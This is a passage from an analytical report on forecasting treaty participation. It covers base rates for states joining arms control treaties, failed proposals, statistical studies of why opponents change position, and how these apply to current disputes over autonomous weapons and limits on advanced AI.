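The wide rule makes the biggest difference for landmines, where it raises the share that later joined from one in five to one in two. The share rises because the rule counts states such as Nauru, Kiribati and Afghanistan, which joined late but had no known objection. Someone who quotes a 50% base rate for states that "stayed out at first" may be including such states without noticing.

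Another mistake, counting only opponents that are still outside the treaty, lowers the share that joined. The fourteen persistent abstainers that the International Campaign to Ban Landmines listed around 2014 were all still outside the treaty, so the list could not include opponents that had already joined, such as Turkey. A forecaster who used it to measure the whole record would get 0 of 14 instead of 3 of 16. Adding Lebanon, which turned against the treaty only in 1999, to the sixteen gives 4 of 17 (24%).

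Changing the coding rule shifts a single treaty's share by at most 33 percentage points. Under the main rule, the share ranges from 6% to 96% across just the four treaties in this table. Two forecasters are therefore more likely to disagree because they chose different treaties than because they coded the states differently.

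## Counting the proposals that never became treaties

The joining rates for the eight treaties apply only once a treaty exists, and a forecaster of AI limits cannot assume that one will. This is a selection problem, because the sample includes only proposals for which negotiators finished a text. The rates are therefore too high for a proposal that has not reached that stage.

Much of the research leaves out proposals that never became treaties. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues analysed 128 agreements that states concluded from 1817 to 2021. In *International Nonregimes*, Dimitrov, Sprinz and colleagues (2007) proposed studying the subjects on which governments have no agreement, such as tactical nuclear weapons.

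### Six proposals that failed or stalled

Diplomats often suggest ideas, so a list of failed proposals needs a rule for what to include. Here a proposal counts as serious if a government formally presented a plan or draft, or if an international body called for a treaty or mandated talks. The start year is the year that happened.

| Proposal | Start | Main blocking states | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
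| Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy | 1946 | Soviet Union | Soviet veto, 1948 |
| Ban on producing fissile material for weapons | 1993 | Pakistan | No negotiations yet |
| Verification protocol for biological weapons | 1994 | United States | Rejected in 2001 |
| CCW limits on anti-vehicle mines | 2001 | Russia, China, Pakistan and others | Talks failed in 2006 |
| CCW protocol on cluster munitions | 2007 | About fifty states that wanted a stronger ban | Talks failed in 2011 |
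| Russian and Chinese draft on weapons in space | 2008 | United States | Revised in 2014, never negotiated |

The United States presented the Baruch Plan, named after its delegate Bernard Baruch, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. Under the plan, an international authority would control all dangerous atomic activity, and no state could use its Security Council veto to protect a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls worked. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs eliminated first and refused to give up its veto.

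Fissile material is the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that powers a nuclear weapon. Supporters of a ban on making more of it disagree about whether to include existing stocks, according to NTI's *Proposed Fissile Material (Cut-off) Treaty (FMCT)*. Pakistan calls a ban on future production alone discriminatory because it fears that India would keep an advantage, Pacific Forum reports. The Conference on Disarmament works by consensus, so Pakistan's objection is enough to prevent talks. Dawn reported that Pakistan's ambassador, Zamir Akram, replied that the Conference also had no consensus on nuclear disarmament, guarantees for states without nuclear weapons or an arms race in space. That was a fair point, because other members were blocking those subjects.

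The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons has no inspections. Its members began negotiating a protocol to add them in 1995, and by 2001 the chairman had a complete draft. The United States rejected it that July, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose American biodefence work and company secrets. The members have since tried again in a working group. According to SIPRI, the group moved from general debate to drafting in 2025. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) reports that the group closed its session that December without a final report. It was due to finalise its recommendations, which would not themselves be a treaty, at a session on 7–11 December 2026.

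The anti-vehicle mine proposal would have required mines to be detectable and, outside marked areas, to stop working after a set time. After the talks failed, the United States and about two dozen other states declared that they would follow similar rules as national policy.

The Russian and Chinese draft would have banned weapons placed in orbit. The United States objected that nobody could verify compliance and that the draft left out missiles fired at satellites from the ground, which both sponsors were developing.

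A major power was the main obstacle in four of the six cases, but the CCW protocol on cluster munitions failed because supporters of a stronger ban refused to accept it.

### How long the successful proposals took

Bennett recorded when someone first suggested each of ten treaties, when a government or international body first officially proposed it, and when negotiators adopted it.

| Treaty | First suggested | First official proposal | Adopted |
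|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 test ban | 1963 | 1963 | 1963 |
| Outer Space Treaty | 1957 | 1966 | 1966 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1958 | 1961 | 1968 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1959 or earlier | 1969 | 1972 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1948 or earlier | 1968 | 1992 |
| 1996 test ban | 1974 or earlier | 1993 | 1996 |
| Mine Ban Treaty | About 1992 | 1996 | 1997 |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | Early 2000s | 2007 | 2008 |
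| New START | Mid-2000s | Unknown | 2010 |
| Arms Trade Treaty | Late 1990s | 2006 | 2013 |

The median wait from official proposal to adoption was three years, and only the Chemical Weapons Convention took longer than seven. The median wait from first suggestion to adoption was nearly ten years. Six of the ten treaties were adopted within ten years of the first suggestion, and eight within twenty. Formal negotiations took about one to eight years.

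These figures cover only successes. Bennett chose the ten from 35 treaties that states had enacted, and planned a separate section on proposals that failed completely. The interviewees agreed that there must be many of these but could not identify them precisely enough to study. Some of the dates are also debatable. Bennett places the idea of the 1963 test ban in 1963, although talks had begun in 1958.

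Bennett also found that shorter negotiations were more likely to succeed, and argued that governments and security conditions have more time to change during long ones. That is plausible, but talks may also be short because the states already agree.

### Where proposals tended to fail

Bennett's strongest predictor of failure was how closely a weapon's military and civilian uses are entangled. That conclusion draws on research by Jane Vaynman and others into why some technologies are hard to control. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examined 24 technologies, from machine guns to cyber weapons. They rated how easily an observer can tell military from civilian versions of each technology and how widely each sector uses it. They expected few agreements where the two versions look alike and both sectors use the technology widely. Bennett names one exception, the ban on biological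 weapons, which has no inspections.

Vaynman and Volpe left out technologies that are not weapons in themselves, including semiconductors and high-performance computers. States had not seriously considered arms control for these technologies, and including them would have made the theory look stronger than it is. Someone forecasting limits on AI may still want to include them, since they are closer to AI than torpedoes are.

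Inspections are another common obstacle. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that a deal needs enough monitoring to expose cheating, but not so much that it helps a rival plan an attack. When no level of monitoring meets both conditions, states don't reach a deal. Between the world wars, France would not accept general arms limits without inspections, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover its military weaknesses. The powers did agree to limit large warships, which spies could count.

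Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Sealed*, seem to contradict this. Using the same database of 128 agreements that Wan and colleagues used, they found that stricter verification did not widen the gap between signing and ratifying, and may have narrowed it slightly. But the database contains only finished agreements. When objections to inspections stop a treaty, they usually do so before anyone can sign it, as with the biological weapons protocol.

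### Estimating the share that succeeds

The eight treaties in the coding table, plus the Outer Space Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Arms Trade Treaty from Bennett's list, make eleven multilateral successes. Ten of them had an agreed text within ten years of the first official proposal. When the six failures are included, 10 of 17 proposals (59%) reached an agreed text in that time.

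Only 13 proposals, those made by 2006, are old enough for a twenty-year count, and 8 of them (62%) produced a text within twenty years. The ten-year and twenty-year shares are close because none of the 17 proposals succeeded in its second decade. The Chemical Weapons Convention took 24 years, and the other successes each took less than ten.

The start dates matter somewhat. If the 1996 test ban were dated from the talks of 1958 instead of the General Assembly's call in 1993, the shares would be 53% and 54%. That treaty is still not in force, so counting it as a binding text is generous.

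The number of failures matters much more, and it is very uncertain. Counting the two other subjects Akram mentioned, nuclear disarmament and guarantees for states without nuclear weapons, would lower the ten-year share to 10 of 19 (53%). Bennett's interviewees also recalled American and Soviet talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, which the two sides abandoned after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The list misses successes too, such as the 2003 CCW protocol on clearing unexploded munitions, but treaties are much easier to find than abandoned drafts.

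Two datasets could improve the estimate. Kreps's *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements* lists agreements proposed since 1945, with dates of signature and entry into force where they exist. Vaynman and Volpe code whether governments floated and rejected ideas before any international talks.

Without a complete count, 40% seems a reasonable working figure for ten years, though anything from 25% to 60% is defensible. The 40% figure would be right if there were about fourteen failures for these eleven treaties, a little over twice as many as in the table. There is little reason to use a higher figure for twenty years, since the second decade added nothing.

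The figure should probably be lower for a treaty with inspections. Wan and colleagues count 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. The list has three treaties that states first officially proposed after 2000, and none of them includes inspections.

### What this does to a forecast for a major power

The 31% chance that a major power drops its resistance to a ban on a weapon in service applies only if the talks succeed, so a forecaster has to multiply it by the chance of success.

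| Failures assumed | Proposals with a text in ten years | Chance that a resisting major power accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59% | 18% |
| 14 | 40% | 12% |
| 30 | 24% | 8% |

On the middle estimate, the chance falls from nearly one in three to about one in eight. Two further adjustments roughly cancel out:

- **Late joining:** a major power that still opposes the finished treaty has a 3–6% chance of joining in the following decade. This adds about one percentage point.
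- **Ratification:** major powers ratified 18 of the 20 signatures they put on the eight treaties. Multiplying by 90% takes off about one point. The five powers that changed position all ratified, so this may be too cautious. On the other hand, Andersson Sundén and colleagues point to the Arms Trade Treaty, which the United States signed but never ratified, and which President Trump renounced in 2019.

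Multiplying the two probabilities assumes that the steps are independent, but the choice of forum affects both. Talks that require consensus are less likely to produce a text, but the major powers are more likely to accept a text that results. Negotiating a stand-alone treaty has the opposite effects. The 12% is an average over both routes, so a forecaster who knows which route the talks will take should adjust it.

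### Whether blocked talks lead to treaties elsewhere

Supporters of stand-alone treaties reply that a blocked proposal can often still succeed. Wan and colleagues recommend a stand-alone treaty for autonomous weapons. They credit the success of the cluster munitions talks to a goal agreed in advance, a two-year deadline, voting and a role for campaigners. They accept that such a treaty would not immediately bind the largest military powers, but expect its standards to spread.

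The record supports the first part of the reply. Consensus bodies blocked nine of the proposals discussed here, and four became treaties by another route: the landmine and cluster munition bans, the 1996 test ban, and the Arms Trade Treaty, which the General Assembly adopted by majority vote. All four were adopted within two years of being blocked. The other five have been stuck for at least fifteen years, so a blocked proposal that has not become a treaty within two or three years probably won't.

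Moving a blocked proposal to another forum raises the chance that some states will accept binding limits, but barely changes the chance that the state that blocked it will. Russia, China, India and Pakistan are still outside the landmine and cluster munition bans, and India is still outside the test ban. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty in March 2013 and remain outside it. China abstained in the vote on that treaty and joined in 2020, but the treaty regulates exports and does not require members to give up any weapon.

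It may even lower that chance. The CCW protocol proposed in 2011 would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and let states keep many newer ones. The United States, Russia and China were ready to accept it. The states that blocked it, most of which had joined or signed the stronger 2008 treaty, argued that a weaker one would make the remaining weapons look legitimate. They may have been right, but the three powers have since accepted no treaty limits specific to cluster munitions.

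## Finding what made opponents change their position

The joining rates calculated so far are averages over very different states. Turkey and North Korea were both early opponents of the landmine ban, but giving each the same 0.7% chance of joining a year ignores most of what is known about them. To adjust a base rate, a forecaster needs to know what separated the states that joined from those that stayed out. Political scientists have studied this since the early 2000s, mainly for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They largely agree that states with dangerous neighbours join later. The evidence on alliances, democracy, treaty design and the spread of norms is much more mixed.

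### How survival analysis works

Most of these studies use survival analysis, which is best known from medical research on how long patients live after a treatment. The studies use it to analyze how long states stay outside a treaty before joining. Like the joining rate, it accounts for censoring, but it can also examine several conditions at once.

The most common version, the Cox model, compares each state that joins with all the states still outside the treaty at that moment. If, for example, 100 states are outside and 40 of them have a military rival, about 40% of the next states to join should have a rival if rivalry makes no difference. If the share over many joinings is closer to 28%, states with rivals are joining at a rate about 41% lower than the others. The model holds the other measured conditions constant in this comparison.

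If a state would otherwise join at a rate of 10% a year, a 41% cut lowers that rate to 5.9% and the state's chance of joining within ten years from 63% to 45%. That is a real delay, but the state may well join eventually.

### Rivals and protectors

The most detailed figures come from Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, who treats the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a contract that the nuclear powers offered to everyone else. Two rival neighbours would both be better off if neither had the bomb, but each fears being the only one without it, so the worse the rivalry, the more a state gives up by signing. An offer generous enough to win over the most reluctant state would give all the others more than they needed, and a separate deal with every state would take too much negotiating. In Verdier's model, the nuclear powers therefore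 rely on the treaty alone to attract states that give up little by signing, and add security guarantees or other benefits for those in the middle. They exclude and penalise the states that would give up the most.

Verdier then ran Cox models on when states ratified. The main model covered 157 countries, 151 of which ratified, and left out the five recognised nuclear powers.

| Condition | Change in the yearly rate of joining |
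|---|---|
| Long-running military rivalry | −41% |
| Defence guarantee from the United States or the Soviet Union (later Russia) | +71% |
| Member of the Rio Pact, the defence treaty of the Americas | −57% |
| Income per person higher by one standard deviation | −35% |
| Population larger by one standard deviation | −23% |
| American aid per person higher by one standard deviation | +4% |
| Years 1991–2002 | +131% |

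Verdier interprets the results for income and population as a sign that states able to afford a bomb give up more by joining. That is plausible, but rich countries also had nuclear industries to protect. Japan, for example, spent years negotiating inspection terms.

These figures are uncertain. In the first version of the model, neither the threats a state faced nor its guarantees had a statistically significant effect. They became significant only after Verdier added a separate term for the Rio Pact, and Verdier had no ready explanation for why the pact's members were slow to join. A standard test also indicated that the effect of rivalry changed over time, so 41% is an average over stronger and weaker periods. Verdier also assumed that the superpowers were equally determined to stop the spread of nuclear weapons throughout the period, which O'Mahoney's account of American policy before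 and after India's 1974 nuclear test contradicts.

Christopher Way and Karthika Sasikumar had studied the same treaty in 2004, considering a wide range of economic, security and political motives, including whether a defence pact matters more to a state in a dangerous region. *State commitments and inhumane conventional weapons* (Karlas, 2023) summarises this research as finding that alliances with a superpower encouraged states to ratify and involvement in military disputes discouraged them. Way and Sasikumar, like Verdier, credited the United States with South Korea's ratification, but O'Mahoney traced it to Canada. A dataset that records only superpower pressure will miss cases like South Korea's.

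Karlas's own study is a survival analysis of the CCW, the Mine Ban Treaty and the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Karlas argues that democracies, and states in regions where many others have ratified, tend to join these treaties, while an insecure environment delays or prevents joining. How much each condition matters depends on how much the particular treaty reduces a state's security. Karlas also objects to measuring insecurity by past military disputes alone, because a state can want a weapon against a neighbour it seldom fights. Finland, for example, had been at peace with Moscow for more than sixty years when it joined the landmine ban in 2012, but it had stayed out until then because of its border with Russia.

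A second study, Karlas's *Multilateral arms control*, covers eight universal arms control treaties and 205 states from 1963 to 2018. Democracy and ratification by a state's political peers again sped up joining, while external threats and possession of the banned or regulated weapon slowed it. This is the most useful of the studies for correcting a base rate because it includes possession directly, whereas Verdier had to infer how burdensome joining would be from a state's wealth, size and rivalries.

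*Treaty legalization, security interests, and ratification of multilateral disarmament treaties* (Onderco and Vignoli, 2025) examines how long states took to ratify disarmament treaties between 1976 and 2020. Rivalry slowed ratification here too, but the evidence that alliances sped it up was statistically weak, in contrast to Verdier's 71%.

The two results on alliances may both be right. Most American allies ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty before 1976, and Washington generally wanted them to join, despite Nixon's private advice to Japan. In 2016 Washington urged its NATO allies to vote against talks on banning nuclear weapons, and nearly all of them did. If allies tend to follow their protector, an alliance will lead them to join some treaties sooner and keep them out of others, so an average across treaties will show little effect. The major powers have no protector, so this condition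 hardly matters for them.

### Democracy and changes of government

Karlas found that democracies join arms treaties sooner, but Verdier found no clear effect of democracy on joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Differences between the treaties may explain the different results. Campaign groups pushed hard for the landmine and cluster munition bans, and elected governments are more exposed to such pressure. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had no comparable campaign, and many dictatorships with no nuclear ambitions joined it early.

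*Leader ideology and state commitment to multilateral treaties* (Vignoli and Onderco, 2024) tested whether a leader's ideology affects how quickly a country ratifies treaties. It used 350 treaties on all subjects deposited with the UN Secretary-General since 1945. During the Cold War, countries with left-wing leaders ratified faster than those with right-wing leaders, but only in democracies. After the Cold War, the difference was negligible.

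Some of the cases don't fit that well. France and Britain accepted the landmine ban within months of left-wing election victories in 1997, and American policy on mines has changed with the party in the White House ever since. Vignoli and Onderco add the example of Brazil, which signed the 2017 nuclear ban under President Michel Temer, stopped ratification under the far-right Jair Bolsonaro, and resumed it under the left-wing Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. Party may matter a lot for a few contested treaties and very little for the hundreds of routine ones. But people remember the cases where an election changed policy and forget those where it didn't, so the average deserves some weight. An election is a reason to recheck a forecast, but probably not to change it much in advance.

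### Whether the design of a treaty matters

Onderco and Vignoli also scored treaties on obligation (how strictly a treaty binds its members), precision (how clearly its rules define what members must do), and delegation (how much authority it gives to an outside body such as an inspectorate). States were slower to join treaties with stricter obligations but faster to join those with more precise rules or more delegation.

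The result for delegation is surprising because governments often object to inspectors. *Membership* (Kaplow 2022) offers a possible explanation based on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Kaplow argues that states are reluctant to give up nuclear weapons unless they believe others will comply, so strong verification and enforcement make joining more attractive. He tested this on data about the treaty's membership and illustrated it with the ratification decisions of Australia and Switzerland. His argument goes against a common view among scholars that demanding agreements attract fewer members.

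Verdier's figures offer some support. Between 1977 and 1991, states joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty about half as fast as in the years before and after. For most of that period, the main nuclear exporters had stopped meeting to coordinate their controls, and inspections stayed weak. But the period also covers the last phase of the Cold War, and the data cannot separate its effect from the effects of uncoordinated controls and weak inspections.

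Andersson Sundén and colleagues came to a different conclusion using Uppsala University's database of 128 agreements. They looked at verification, procedures for compliance and disputes, and whether an agreement was bilateral or multilateral. None of these had a statistically significant relationship with the ratification gap, the share of a treaty's signatories that have not ratified it. The researchers suggest that domestic politics matters more.

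This conflicts with Onderco and Vignoli less than it seems. The ratification gap leaves out every state that never signed, and it doesn't distinguish a state that ratified after twenty years from one that took a single year. All 133 signatories of the Mine Ban Treaty have ratified, so its gap is zero, although 35 states are outside it. The database also includes the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, which has a gap of 100% because its drafters never intended it to be ratified. The gap also depends on the date of the count. The Uppsala team put it at 25% for the Arms Trade Treaty but noted that newer UN records show 25 of 143 signatories still to ratify, or 17%.

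The team did the work in a two-day research sprint in April 2026, and a rough measure can easily miss a moderate effect. They did not test obligation or precision. Their weak result for verification points in the same direction as the one for delegation. The Uppsala finding seems more useful as a warning against expecting much from clever drafting than as evidence that design has no effect.

Onderco and Vignoli's result rests on the small number of disarmament treaties since 1976. States considering the same treaty face nearly the same design, so having many states in the data does not provide more designs to compare. The Chemical Weapons Convention has detailed rules, a strong inspectorate and 193 members, but it also restricts trade with non-members. One treaty like that could account for much of the apparent benefit of delegation. Delegation can also help only once a treaty text exists.

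### Whether norms spread or states join what costs them little

In 1998 the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink set out an influential theory of how norms spread. Campaigners first persuade a few governments. The tipping point comes when about a third of all states, including some whose participation is critical, have accepted the norm. Others then follow quickly, largely to look respectable to other governments. Eventually most people take the norm for granted. Landmines were one of their examples. About 60 states supported a ban by May 1997, and 122 signed the treaty that December.

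The theory describes the rush before the signing well, including the French and British changes of position, but it describes the behavior of opponents much less well. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 with more than forty members, roughly a third of the states that then existed, yet half of its early opponents took twenty years to join. For the landmine ban, the yearly rate at which non-signers joined fell from 5.0% to 1.1% as membership grew.

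Verdier tested whether a larger membership drew in more states by adding the total number of ratifications to the model, and found no sign that it did. This test is weaker than it sounds because the total is the same for every state on a given day. The model can therefore only compare earlier years with later ones, and much else changed between them. Kaplow, studying the same treaty, counts growing membership among the things that attracted states, because it reassured them that others would keep the bargain.

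Karlas's more basic objection is that all governments heard the same global campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions, so the campaigns cannot explain why some ratified and others didn't. A regional version of the theory avoids this problem because regions differ. Both of Karlas's studies found that states join faster when others in their region or peer group have joined, and research on the 2017 nuclear ban found much the same. But neighbours also share threats and often decide together, as Greece and Turkey did. The Baltic states and Poland also left the landmine ban together, so neighbours can influence states to leave as well as to join.

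Adam Bower, another political scientist, argues that norms can work without the great powers. He says a treaty changes the standards by which governments judge one another, and even states that reject it start to behave differently. The long American restraint on landmines supports this, as do France and China, which stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere without joining the 1963 ban. Russia's use of mines in Ukraine counts against it. For a forecast about binding limits, Bower's argument is mostly a reason to forecast states' behaviour separately from whether they join.

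The rival view is that states join treaties that require them to give up little. Verdier's account of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is a version of this view, and the findings on weapon possession and heavy obligations fit it well. The argument would be circular if it inferred from a state's refusal that joining would have been burdensome. The studies avoid this by measuring conditions that existed before the state decided, such as whether it had the weapon.

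How much a state must give up doesn't explain when it joins a treaty. Guinea and Malawi had no nuclear programme to give up and still took 17 and 18 years to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Having little to give up seems to make joining possible, but it doesn't give a state a reason to join this year instead of next. Something else has to prompt the decision, such as the new Chinese weapon and the hostile publicity that preceded the American reversal on blinding lasers in 1995.

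### Separating a treaty's effect from who joins it

If states mostly join treaties that require little of them, joining may not change what they do. The effect is hard to measure because governments choose whether to join. States that never wanted nuclear weapons readily join the NPT and then don't build any, which makes the treaty look effective whether it is or not. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that six of thirteen statistical studies linked the treaty to less proliferation, while seven found mixed results or no significant link.

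Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to get around this in 2016 with a method called matching. They estimated how likely each country was to have ratified in each year, given its other characteristics. They then paired similar countries, one inside the treaty and one outside it. The yearly probability of pursuing nuclear weapons was 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members.

If that is right, the treaty restrains states that might otherwise have tried to build a bomb, and it is worth forecasting who will join. The method is only as good as its pairing of similar countries. Governments that want a bomb hide their intentions, so two countries that look alike on paper may have quite different aims. CSIS notes that this hidden difference would have to be quite large to reverse the result. Libya, Iraq and North Korea all ran secret programmes while they were members, so signing did not always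 bring restraint.

The same problem affects the conditions that seem to speed up joining. Argentina and Brazil joined the treaty after ending their nuclear rivalry, but this doesn't show that the rivalry had kept them out. Civilian governments had replaced military ones in both countries, and that change may have both ended the rivalry and led them to join.

### Why these results need care with opponents and major powers

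None of these studies looks at early opponents as a separate group. Verdier's main sample had 151 ratifications in 1,246 country-years of waiting, or about 12% a year, while early opponents of the same treaty joined at 5.0% a year. The factors that speed up ratification by slow governments may have little effect on those that have publicly refused.

The joining rate of 0.7% a year for opponents of the landmine ban is low partly because so many of them have serious rivals, so cutting it by another 41% for rivalry would count the same thing twice. The cut should instead be made relative to opponents without rivals. If three-quarters of the opponents have rivals, Verdier's figure would imply a rate of about 0.6% a year for those with rivals and 1.0% for those without, or 6% and 10% over ten years. This applies a nuclear estimate to a different weapon, so it is only a guide to the size of the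 adjustment, which is small.

The statistics provide almost no evidence about the major powers. Verdier excluded all five, and they make up only about one in forty states in a dataset of some 200. Their domestic obstacles are also unusual. Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe the US Senate's two-thirds vote as the highest bar to ratification in any democracy, and in China they point to strategic calculation and bargaining between the foreign ministry, the military and other agencies. Evidence on what changes a major power's position has to come from the sixteen cases of opposition in the record and the five changes of position during talks.

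### Conditions ranked by strength of evidence

1. A serious rival delays joining. The studies agree on this across different treaties and periods, and the exits from the landmine ban show that a renewed threat can undo a decision to join. The effect is moderate, 41% in Verdier's estimate.
2. Having the weapon in service keeps states out. Fewer studies measure this directly, but the effect looks much larger. Opponents joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, where none had to give up a weapon, at about seven times the rate for the landmine ban.
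3. States join sooner when their neighbours and political peers have joined. Both of Karlas's studies support this, though shared circumstances probably explain part of it.
4. Pressure or protection from a country that a state depends on speeds joining if that country wants the treaty. The evidence is good for Italy and South Korea in 1975 and weak as a general rule. It barely applies to major powers.
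5. Democracy and a change of government sometimes help. Several cases turned on an election, but the statistical results conflict.
6. Precise rules and credible inspections may attract members once a text exists. This rests on a small number of treaties.
7. A growing total membership may draw in the remaining states. Verdier and Kaplow reached opposite results on the same treaty, and most early opponents waited long after a third of the world had joined.

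## Comparing today's disputes over AI limits with the past cases

Governments disagree about two kinds of limit on AI, and the past cases apply to them differently. The first is limits on autonomous weapons, which states have discussed in the CCW since 2014. Enough states have voted, stalled or refused for a coder to start filling in the coding table. The second is limits on developing advanced AI, such as a cap on the computing power a company may use to train a model, and these are at a much earlier stage. The General Assembly has never voted on one, so a coder has to work from what governments say about international rules for AI in general.

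### The Geneva conference of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 the CCW's members opened a five-day review conference in Geneva. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on autonomous weapons. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of reporting by the Guardian, lists France, Germany and Italy among 50 states that had called in October for a strict negotiating mandate. Britain did not back the call. The 50 states, led by Ireland, proposed 25 days of talks in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year.

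Jurist reports that halfway through the conference Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) gives the campaign's worldwide total as 130, with about a dozen states opposed. The CCW has only 128 parties, so the 130 must include states outside it. Both counts come from a group that wants a treaty, and "open to negotiating" is a loose test, but nobody disputes that supporters were a clear majority.

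*Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (Arete News, 2026) describes how Russia held up the opening day with a dispute over observers' rights. Løvold followed what happened to the proposed mandate afterward.

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol" |
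| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to spell out existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

By 2:00 on Saturday the majority had dropped any commitment to a binding result, but Russia still refused the word "negotiate". Its delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. That suggests Russia objected to holding talks at all, and that a weaker draft would not have won it over. Løvold publishes through Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but other reports agree that Russian objections decided the outcome.

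The American role is harder to judge. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Løvold says it worked with Russia to weaken the wording, as it had at a meeting of experts in September. But Russia made the final refusal, and nobody can tell whether the United States would have blocked the 2:00 wording if Russia had accepted it. Under a consensus rule, one determined opponent can spare others from refusing in public, so a coder who counts only the last objector will probably miss other opponents.

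The expert group now has until 2028 to draft the instrument, and members will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate. Under the coding rules, the conference produced another round of preparatory work rather than a negotiation, and any of the 128 parties can stop that work.

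### How votes in the General Assembly have moved

Austria has brought a resolution on autonomous weapons to the General Assembly every year since 2023. No state can veto a resolution there, so the votes show positions that the consensus rule can hide. The first two tallies come from Human Rights Watch (2024) and the third from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

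| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | For | Against | Abstained |
| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | For | Against | Abstained |
| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against | Against | Abstained |

The totals hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, but several states moved. The United States went from voting in favour to voting against, and Israel from abstaining to voting against. India moved the other way, voting against in 2023, abstaining in 2024 and doing neither in 2025. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Romania and Ukraine also abstained in 2024 and neither abstained nor voted against in 2025, though Poland still abstained. A state that did neither may have missed the vote, so this is weaker evidence of support than a recorded vote in favour.

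The American change matters most for a forecast. The likelier explanation for it is that the United States had a new president by 2025, since the resolution had not become tougher. In 2024 the Assembly set up consultations in New York, which 96 states attended the following May. In 2025 it only encouraged further exchanges and asked CCW members to finish the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) called this a "modest approach".

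The United States opposed a treaty before that vote. According to Human Rights Watch, the 2024 resolution did not mandate treaty talks because a few states, notably the United States, vigorously opposed such a mandate. The Biden administration then voted for the weakened resolution. A forecaster who relied only on the votes would date American opposition to 2025, at least a year too late.

In the latest committee vote, in autumn 2026, 163 states supported the UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The committee votes in favour were 161 in 2024 and 156 in 2025.

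### Provisional codes for autonomous weapons

The coding rules rely on the vote on a finished text, and there isn't one yet. These entries are therefore provisional.

| Major power | Evidence so far | Objection | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Voted against three times, refused a mandate in 2026 | To the idea: says existing law is enough | Early opponent |
| United States | Voted against in 2025, opposed a mandate in 2024 and 2026 | To the idea of binding rules | Early opponent |
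| China | Abstained three times | Not clear | Undecided |
| United Kingdom | Voted in favour, did not back the October call | Doubts that new law is necessary | Not an opponent |
| France | Voted in favour, backed the October call | None | Supporter |

China is the hardest country to classify. Since 2018 it has told the CCW that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defines them very narrowly, for example as weapons that nobody can stop once they have started. If China abstains on a finished treaty, it counts as an early opponent under the coding rules. If negotiators adopt something close to its definition, it could join while giving up almost nothing, since few armies would want such weapons.

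The cost column is uncertain for all five. Human Rights Watch notes that some autonomous weapons have existed for years, though they work only against limited targets and in limited places. Activists told the Associated Press that armed drones have already struck targets independently in a few conflicts, though such use is not widespread (ABC News). A broad ban would therefore take away weapons in service, while a narrow one would take away only a future option. What the five would have to give up may also change before the expert group finishes in 2028, because armies are still buying these weapons. India likewise had more to give up by joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty the longer it waited.

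### Where the major powers stand on limiting advanced AI

No major power has proposed a treaty that would cap the development of advanced AI, so none can yet be counted as an early opponent of one. The best available evidence is how each has responded to weaker ideas.

In December 2025 the General Assembly voted on two other AI resolutions. One, on AI in the military, set up informal exchanges in Geneva and passed by 167 votes to 5. The other demanded human control over nuclear command systems that use AI and passed by 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions.

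| Major power | Voted against the military AI resolution | Voted against the nuclear command resolution | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | Refused the declaration of the February 2025 AI summit in Paris |
| Russia | Yes | Yes | |
| China | No | No | Proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in July 2025 |
| United Kingdom | No | Yes | Refused the declaration of the February 2025 summit |
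| France | No | Yes | Hosted the summit, signed the Paris Call of November 2026 |

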